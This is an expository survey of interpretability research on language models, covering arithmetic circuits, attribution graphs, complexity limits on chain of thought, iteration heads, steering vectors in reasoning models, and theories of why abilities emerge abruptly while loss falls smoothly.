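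The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron for even results follows a wave of period 2, and one for results ending in 8 can be built from waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and these models kept about 75% of the real neurons' accuracy. Researchers still dispute whether *a* + *b* first appears through trigonometric products that work for all numbers or through many separate rules that each cover some of them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

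### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers studied addition in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing its computation one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active parts of a model influence one another and the answer.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLPs. It has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs, so that the final output exactly matches the original model's. They also fix the attention patterns and layer-normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

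With these fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. The contribution of one feature to another is

activation of the first feature × virtual weight between the two

A feature with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. These contributions are the links of the graph. The researchers remove the weak links, group similar features by hand, and then suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

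*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths in the graph. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. This resembles the division between slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL, although the models and methods were different. Some features acted like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This is closer to a bag of heuristics than to the Clock.

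The researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even then, a graph shows only part of the computation. The corrections stand for whatever the substitute failed to capture. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why each head attended where it did, which is most of the mechanism in an induction head.

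## What written reasoning steps add

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it computes the answer in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes out a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use everything written so far. Among the LaMDA models in Wei and colleagues' report, chain of thought helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters. Complexity theory explains what the extra passes make possible, and experiments show how some trained models use the written steps.

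### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups in a row, and the cups are swapped according to a list. If the ball starts at place 1, the swaps 1–3, 3–5 and 2–5 move it to places 3, 5 and 2 in turn. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, but a transformer with 50 layers has only 50 rounds of attention before it must answer, however long the list is.

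The model can use fewer rounds by working in parallel. Two swaps in a row equal one rearrangement of the cups, and only 120 rearrangements exist, so a layer could combine all the neighbouring pairs in the list at once. This would reduce 1,024 swaps to 512 rearrangements, then 256, and to one after ten rounds. A longer list needs more rounds, but the number of layers stays the same.

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. In the first three classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

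| Class | How its problems can be solved |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | By circuits of fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | By the same circuits with added majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | By circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| P | By an ordinary step-by-step program whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input length |

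Majority gates allow a circuit to count, so a TC⁰ circuit can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and an AC⁰ circuit can't. Tracking the cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If a TC⁰ circuit could do it, TC⁰ circuits could solve everything in NC¹, which theorists widely believe to be impossible. (The difficulty begins with five objects. Rearrangements of four or fewer have a simpler structure that a fixed-depth circuit can exploit.)

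*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. These results assume a fixed number of layers and limited precision, usually with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit for models that store every number in a small, fixed number of bits and round after each addition, as real hardware does. These models can solve only problems in AC⁰, so they can't determine whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

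### How many steps are needed

The difficulty goes away if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap. Once it has written "5", the next forward pass only has to find the next swap and apply it. Each written token re-enters the model at the first layer, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of steps *t* affects what a transformer can compute from an input of *n* tokens:

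TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with about *t* written steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. TIME(t) is the set of problems it can solve in about *t* operations, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about *s* cells of tape.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
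|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory; probably not whether a one-way road network connects two towns |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading, including tracking the cups |
| About *n*² | Whether a one-way road network connects two towns |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

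For 1,000 swaps, a logarithmic number of steps is about ten. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no problem for which so few steps would help, and Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, these steps add nothing. Ten steps with two possible tokens each allow only 1,024 chains, so a circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

To prove that *t* steps are enough for *t* operations, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, with one written token per operation. At each step the model needs the symbol in the current cell of the tape, so it has to find the last time the machine visited that cell. The cell's position is the sum of the earlier moves, but attention computes averages, so a position three cells to the right of the start appears as 3/10 after ten moves and as 3/15 after fifteen.

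Layer normalisation solves this problem by removing differences of scale. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/15, 1/15) both point in the direction of (3, 1), so they match after rescaling. The construction needs a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, and attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches, so the model it describes is similar but not identical to real transformers.

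In Li and colleagues' construction, the model writes the value of one gate per step, so *T* steps can imitate any circuit with about *T* gates. For a circuit that computes "B and not A", the model first writes the value of "not A", then reads that value and B to compute the result. The position embeddings hold the list of gates, which can differ for every input length. The theorem therefore proves that suitable weights exist for each length, but not that a single model works for all of them.

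Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied problems closer to school mathematics. They worked with remainders modulo a prime to limit the numbers to a finite set. They proved that unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve every system of linear equations. With written steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations. For example, the model rewrites 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 as 2 × 7 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9. Each step requires one small operation and a lot of copying, which attention does well. They extended the result to dynamic programming, a general method for solving a large problem by working through a table of smaller ones.

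### Training with and without the steps

A worked solution also gives a model more information to learn from, so an improvement after training on written steps might be unrelated to depth. Li and colleagues separated the two explanations. In one condition, the model wrote the intermediate results and then received them as input. In another, called "hint", it had to predict the same results at earlier positions but never received them as input.

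On rearrangements of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five places. Written steps solved the task and hints did not, so the benefit came from feeding the results back. Hints worked better for addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰. Shallow models with hints did well on sequences of moderate length, although written steps still helped on long ones.

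Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two dynamic-programming tasks. Three-layer models trained to write out their steps were nearly perfect on all four, even when a solution ran to about 500 tokens. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy with up to five layers, and did worse as the problems got longer. The three-layer model trained on written steps still got over 95% of arithmetic problems right when 30% of its training examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token. When trained on expressions with up to 15 operators, it also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

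In these experiments, training found a solution, which the theorems don't guarantee. But the models were trained on up to a million problems of one type, each with a full solution in a fixed format, and ordinary text contains nothing that regular.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results concern inputs of unlimited length. Ten rounds of pairwise combination cover 1,024 swaps, so a large language model might have enough layers to follow any list a user is likely to give it, though it may not have learned to do so.

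The theorems also don't explain why chain of thought was an emergent ability. A five-layer model can write out the solution to an expression of any length, yet LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to benefit from chain of thought. Feng and colleagues list the role of model size as an open question. Part of the answer may be that their constructed model only carries out one fixed procedure, while a language model must also understand the question and decide which steps to write.

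The theorems also don't show that a model's answer depends on the steps it has written. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that examples with incorrect reasoning can still improve a model's answers. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did no better than when it answered directly. The theory predicts this for serial problems, because the dots are known in advance, so the model can process them all at once and gains no depth.

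However, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, also reports experiments in which models solved complex tasks by writing only dots, so the text contained none of the reasoning. The two findings are compatible if those tasks can be done in parallel, because each dot gives the model another position at which to compute.

### Steps that are common in the training text

Written steps also help with questions that need only two or three steps, where depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, offers a Bayesian explanation based on the training text. Each message *x* expresses a hidden intention θ, and a model that has learned the distribution of text perfectly continues according to how often one intention follows another. For a question x₀ and a conclusion xₘ,

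p(xₘ | x₀) = q(θₘ | θ₀) q(xₘ | θₘ)

If few texts go directly from such a question to its conclusion, the first factor is tiny. With the intermediate steps in the prompt, it becomes q(θₘ | θ₀, …, θₘ₋₁), which is much larger because the last step of an argument often follows the steps before it. If going directly to the conclusion has a probability of 0.001 and each of four successive steps has a probability of 0.9, a model that writes all four steps itself reaches the conclusion with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

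But a low probability for the right answer matters only if some wrong answer has a higher one, and the formula doesn't show that. *Why think step by step?* (2023) offers a possible reason, proposing that training data have a local structure, in which closely related things often appear together and distant ones rarely do. A model then has few examples from which to learn a direct link between distant things, so it estimates that link badly. It may do better on a question about the capital of France if it first states which city that is.

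Jiang accepts that the theory doesn't apply to small models, whose predictions can be arbitrarily far from the true distribution. Emergent abilities should appear once that gap is small enough, but the theory doesn't predict the model size at which this happens. Jiang's simulations tested in-context learning on artificial languages, not chain of thought.

### Iteration heads

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) found a circuit in small transformers that uses written steps. They trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on tasks that update a state as they go through a list. In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For the input 1 0 1 1, the model should write 1 1 0 1.

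To write each state, the model needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and the next input item. Finding that item takes both layers. Suppose the input occupies positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at position 5, and the model is about to write the third state. It is then at position 7, which holds the second state.

1. The first head attends to the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
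2. The first MLP calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and retrieves the item there, 1.
4. The second MLP combines this with the previous state, also 1, and produces 0.

The attention patterns of the trained models matched this design. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers removed all other attention, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either head from attending to its target. Like an induction head, an iteration head has a second layer that relies on what the first has retrieved, but it searches by position instead of matching tokens.

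Only the last part of the circuit depends on the task. Cabannes and colleagues took a model trained to copy its input, retrained only the second MLP, and got 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 epochs. They also trained models for 200 epochs on another task (multiply the state by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 11). These models then learned parity in fewer than 30 more epochs, whereas models starting from random weights needed about 1,000. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in the training data could help language models in the same way, by forming circuits that other kinds of reasoning can reuse.

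The circuit is not the only solution. Models with small residual streams had trouble with the subtraction. In some, the first layer stored neighbouring items in pairs, and the model then attended only to every second position. Even a one-layer model learned to write correct parity steps. For parity on lists of up to 32 items, narrow models did better when they answered directly, because counting the 1s was easier for them than working out positions.

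### Parallel routes in Llama 2

The next fact a language model needs isn't always at the same position in the text. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions about invented creatures, so that it couldn't rely on stored knowledge. Given "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", the model had to decide whether Max is bright. It wrote that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on.

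Dutta and colleagues divided this text into ten subtasks, each of which involved choosing what to write next, copying a fact or drawing a conclusion. Largely the same heads served all three activities, although the researchers had expected a different circuit for each. The model kept over 90% of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads. In the first half of the layers, heads moved information between related words, for example from "lempuses" to "tumpuses". The heads that wrote the answer were all in the 16th of the 32 layers or later.

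Several heads wrote the same answer at once. Some took it from the question, others from the steps already written, and a few from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same invented word had a different role. Heads mostly drew on the question for copied facts, but some drew on the written steps for conclusions such as "Max is a tumpus".

*Opening the Black Box* interprets this as the model working toward a direct answer while also following the written procedure. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the routes supplied the next word of a step, which wasn't necessarily the final answer. Dutta and colleagues also traced the routes without switching any off, to avoid triggering backups, so their results don't show how much the model depends on each one.

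Anthropic researchers found two-step reasoning in a model that wrote no steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, with a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so it used the intermediate result.

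A model can link two facts within a single forward pass, so a written step may merely report something its layers have already computed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that circuit tracing can distinguish real computation from rationalisation after the fact, but the method is laborious and works on only one example at a time.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, in which they check results, try examples and abandon approaches that fail. Developers train some of these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and others by distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one. Either method might create new mechanisms or make better use of those already in the base model, the version before this training.

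Some of these behaviours correspond to directions in the residual stream. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes experiments on two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding a vector made the models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran its reasoning texts through the base model and recorded the internal values 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. They then subtracted the average over all the texts to get a steering vector.

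This vector, which came entirely from the base model, made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a vector from the distilled model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The representation therefore existed before the reasoning training, and the training gave it a new use. The base model's vector did not directly promote words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. It can't be the whole mechanism, because the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present.

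Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two training methods in nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences of each reasoning model into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result, and trained one steering vector per type for the base model. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state selects a type, and the hybrid adds the matching vector. Their measure of success is

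share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the share is 75%.

| Training of the reasoning model | Average share recovered on mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (four models) | About 76% |
| Distillation (four models) | About 11% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (one model) | About 20% |

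In the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The hybrid is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it uses so few vectors. But it relies on the reasoning model at every token, so the result shows only that the base model can carry out the steps under guidance, and leaves open whether it could choose them alone. The low figure for distillation is weaker evidence that distillation installs new mechanisms, because it shows only that a few vectors failed to reproduce what those models had learned.

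In Ward and colleagues' distilled model, backtracking used a direction already present in the base model but needed a new connection to act on it. The evidence that reinforcement learning also uses existing mechanisms comes from a single series of models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

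## Why abilities arrive abruptly while overall loss falls smoothly

A language model's average loss falls smoothly during training, except for a bump when induction heads form. But the probability of the right answer to a single prompt can jump from one checkpoint to the next. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces such jumps to attention patterns that a model learns suddenly, at a time that depends on the random seed.

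The experiments used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Every task was a single prompt. An ability counted as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

| Task | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|
| Copying | The last token of a string that the prompt has already shown once in full |
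| In-context repetition | "tion" after "atten", when the whole word occurred earlier |
| Pattern completion | The next number in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | "Mary", after a sentence in which John gives something to her |

With some seeds, the smaller models learned the copying task, and with others they never did. All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. Zhao and colleagues had found that the seed can determine whether a model ends up with an ability, and in these runs the seed also affected when the model learned it.

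Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran both on the same prompt, copied one head's attention pattern from the later model into the earlier one, and measured how much more likely the right token became. The earlier model kept its own weights, so the head attended to different positions but still read and wrote information as before. Copying the patterns of the 16 most effective heads recovered most of the jump, so the earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation. In the copying task, two of these heads spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier model. In the later model, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy.

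This is good evidence that attention patterns hold the ability back, but it has some gaps. A head's pattern depends on what the lower layers have written to the residual stream, so a copied pattern also includes the effect of any improvement in those layers. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used for the test, which makes a large result more likely. Most of the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Probability can also hide early progress, even though it is a continuous measure. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a graph of probability, but it lowers the loss on that token by 4.6.

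Performance on different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times within one run. In the 410-million-parameter models, any two copying prompts shared about 23% of their most effective heads, compared with 5% expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns how to copy and when to copy through separate circuits. If so, the average score on a test with many prompts would rise more gradually, because it would combine many jumps.

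### Model size and the timing of induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size makes no detectable difference to when induction heads form. This seems to contradict these results, but the two projects timed different events. Aoyama and colleagues timed the start of the rise in prefix matching, about 390 updates into Pythia's training by their formula. Baherwani and colleagues timed when a model gets a particular prompt right, which can happen much later.

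Induction heads most directly solve in-context repetition, and that ability appeared early even in small models. An induction head should also solve the copying prompt, which lists numbers and then repeats the list up to the 8, because it can find the earlier 8 and predict the 9 that followed. But some small models never solved this prompt, so being able to repeat a word is not enough. Other predictions may compete with the head's signal, or the task may need more heads than a small model has trained for it.

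This doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because the average time for in-context repetition also fell as model size increased. The two projects covered different ranges of model size (the smallest model in Aoyama and colleagues' comparison had 50 million parameters), and neither measured both events in the same runs. Larger models might start forming induction heads at the same time as small ones but finish sooner.

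### Attention patterns that are hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks that have one. In the first, the model reads a string of 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay fixed throughout training, and the model has to discover them.

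The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the model learned one more output bit. In the case examined closely, two attention heads that had been attending almost evenly to the whole input concentrated on the right positions at the same moment. The order in which the model learned the bits changed with the random seed.

The researchers then varied the length of the input and the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, the models could learn any pattern. With 16, they had difficulty with patterns that used about half the bits. With 32, they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them. One reason may be the number of possible sets of relevant bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. But that can't be the only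 reason, because the models also made almost no progress with 2 relevant bits out of 32, where there are just 496 possible sets. Evenly spread attention also gives each relevant bit less weight in a longer input.

The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. One of 256 rules governed each sequence, and the model had to infer which one from the earlier rows. The attention pattern is simple and always the same, yet wider rows made the initial plateau longer. With 512 cells per row, the models learned nothing in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly did not change the plateau's length.

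In both tasks, the remaining computation is easy to learn once a model attends to the correct positions. The researchers could remove the plateau by adding a bonus to those positions' attention scores. The model then learned the bit task in under 1,000 steps, even in a version where an unaided model had made almost no progress in 10,000. For the cellular automata, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps whatever the width of the rows.

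These tasks also suggest why larger models do better. More attention heads lowered the loss in both, and Baherwani and colleagues think this is because each head searches for useful patterns independently. If each head has a 5% chance of finding a pattern within a given time, the chance that at least one finds it is 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads, and the 410-million-parameter one has 384. Other ways of enlarging the model helped less reliably. Extra layers helped with the cellular automata but made the bit task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps.

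The bottleneck is partly specific to attention. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using fixed learned weights, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on the cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately for each position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that both tasks depend on fixed positions, and that patterns that depend on the content of the prompt, such as induction, may behave differently. Their language models also had fewer than a billion parameters and fairly elementary abilities.

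### What happens during a plateau

The idea of biasing attention came from Gopalani and Hu (2025), who studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* During the plateau, their models had often learned part of the solution but tended to repeat the same token, and the internal vectors at different positions pointed in nearly the same direction. Attention was improving before the loss fell. Biasing attention towards the right pattern shortened the plateau, so slow learning of that pattern was a cause of the delay. The open model series Pythia and OLMo showed similar repetition and alignment of internal vectors very early in pretraining.

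*The Emergence of Sparse Attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains why improvement is slow at first. It studies a form of linear regression in which only one token in the sequence matters. A head that attends evenly to 100 tokens gives the relevant one an attention weight of 0.01, so the model's later weights receive almost no signal about how to use it. Until those weights use the token, attending to it more hardly lowers the loss. Both therefore improve slowly at first, then speed up together as each gives the other a stronger signal.

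In their analysis, the plateau's length grows as a power of quantities such as sequence length. Repetition shortens the plateau because if the relevant token appears ten times among the 100, evenly spread attention already gives it a total weight of 0.1. This could help explain why repetitive passages contributed so much to the formation of induction heads in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

A small equation captures this kind of mutual dependence. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, and the correct value of the product is *s*:

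loss = ½ (s − ab)²

If both weights are zero, changing only one of them leaves the product at zero, so the loss has no slope. But the loss falls if both weights grow together, and rises if one becomes positive and the other negative. Such a point is called a saddle point, because a saddle slopes down in one direction and up in another. If *a* and *b* start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product u = ab grows at the rate

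du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While *u* is tiny, it grows slowly, which produces the plateau. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived curves of this form for networks without nonlinear functions in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. Those networks learn many such products at the same time and finish learning the strongest first. The table shows three products that all start at one millionth.

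| Correct value *s* | Time to reach half of *s* | Time to go from 10% to 90% of *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |

In what theorists call saddle-to-saddle learning, the loss drops, levels off, and drops again as the network moves from one saddle point to the neighbourhood of the next. The steps depend on small starting values. If the products start at 0.1 instead, all three reach their halfway points before time 1.4, and the steps merge into one smooth decline. The theory shows how a plateau can end abruptly, but real transformers are not linear, so it doesn't predict which abilities of a language model will have such a plateau.

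### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes stages of learning by the shape of the loss around a solution. Its main quantity measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

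V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a model with one weight *w* and a loss of *w*², reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the acceptable range of *w* by a factor of 10, so λ is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of only 3.2, so λ is ¼. The second solution is flatter and works with less precise weights, so it counts as simpler under the theory.

For *n* training examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

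n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The first solution is simpler and is preferred until *n* reaches about 43,000, after which the more accurate one is preferred. Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off between accuracy and complexity to explain why models generalise first and memorise later.

The exact λ of a large network is infeasible to compute, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate it. The method samples weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measures how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method throughout the training of a two-layer transformer on text, and uses the points where the estimate levels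 off to divide training into stages. These stages matched changes inside the model, including the formation of previous-token heads and then of induction heads.

This measure is appealing because, unlike the progress measures for modular addition, it requires no knowledge of the circuit. But so far researchers have successfully used it only to date changes that had already happened, and a change in λ does not identify the ability involved. The formula above describes Bayesian learning from *n* examples, and applying it to the steps of gradient descent is a further assumption.

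### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

A jump on one prompt is hard to see in the average loss if few tokens depend on the skill behind it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns them in order of how often the training text uses them. The share of tokens that need the *k*-th most common skill follows a power law,

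p_k = k^−(1+α) / Z

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. If learning a skill lowers the loss by Δ on the tokens that need it, a model with the *n* most common skills has the loss

L(n) = L_min + Δ (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

L_min is the loss of a model with every skill. An integral approximates the sum, and the result is another power law:

L(n) ≈ L_min + (Δ/αZ) n^−α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the excess loss (the part above L_min) falls as N^−α. A similar argument covers data. Suppose a model must see a skill used τ times to learn it. The *k*-th skill comes up *D*p_k times in a training text of *D* tokens, so the model learns the skills for which *D*p_k is at least τ. The number of learned skills grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

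With α = 0.1, about one token in 21,000 needs the 1,000th skill. Even if learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0001. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times as many skills. The bump from induction fits the theory because copying helps with far more tokens.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with many subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular small set of bits contained an odd number of 1s. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their average loss followed a power law. In Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, but on others it fell gradually, as if several skills contributed.

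To look for skills, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that would change a model's weights in similar ways during training. One group consisted of the next numbers in numbered lists. Baherwani and colleagues later used predicting these numbers as their pattern-completion task and confirmed that models learn to do it abruptly. The sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law with an exponent close to the one the theory requires, although Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative.

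The theory simplifies real training. Frequency alone can't determine the order of learning, because models in the bit task learned the output bits at different times even though every bit appeared equally often. Some skills also depend on others, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head. The power law of skill frequencies is an assumption too, and nobody can count the skills independently of the method used to group them.

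Loss can follow a smooth power law without any underlying jumps in ability. Zhao discusses spectral tails as one mechanism behind power laws. The data contain ever more directions that each matter less, and a model that improves gradually along all of them can have the same loss curve without any discrete skills. The evidence for jumps therefore has to come from individual tokens, tasks or circuits. Some changes may not appear in the loss curve at all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt shifts in vocabulary that were missing from it.

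### Combinations of skills

Most interesting tasks need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how much a model's ability to combine skills improves when its loss falls by a given amount. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a random selection of skills, and assume that a model's mistakes in understanding text are proportional to its excess loss.

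If a model fails at each skill 2% of the time, independently, it fails at a task that needs four skills about 8% of the time and at one that needs eight about 15% of the time. If the failure rate per skill drops to 1%, the model fails at the eight-skill task only about 8% of the time. Halving the errors therefore lets a model combine twice as many skills equally well. With typical scaling exponents of around 0.3 for both parameters and data, increasing both tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. On these assumptions, a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

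The number of possible combinations grows much faster than that. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from 1,000, so a model that handles most of these combinations can't have seen each one in training. This makes it plausible that new abilities appear with scale even though no individual skill changes abruptly. However, the theory assumes that success at text in general carries over to random combinations of skills. It also doesn't explain how a transformer combines two skills, or why some combinations are much harder than others.

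### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

All these theories are meant to explain a steady power law. In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seem to depart from one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using it as a common measure of progress. In *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) lists the abilities that the post associates with different levels of loss.

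| Loss | Associated ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving one long-standing open mathematical problem after another |

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.76 would take 22 months at the old rate and takes three at the new one.

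A scaling law relates loss to resources, not to dates, so a bend in this graph doesn't refute it. Suppose that

L = L_min + A C^−α

where *C* is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If *C* grows by the same factor every year, the loss above L_min shrinks by the same percentage every year, and the yearly drop gets smaller. This is why standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. For the yearly drop to become 7.1 times as large with the same α, the logarithm of *C* has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. If it had been growing by only half every year, an 18-fold increase would be about enough.

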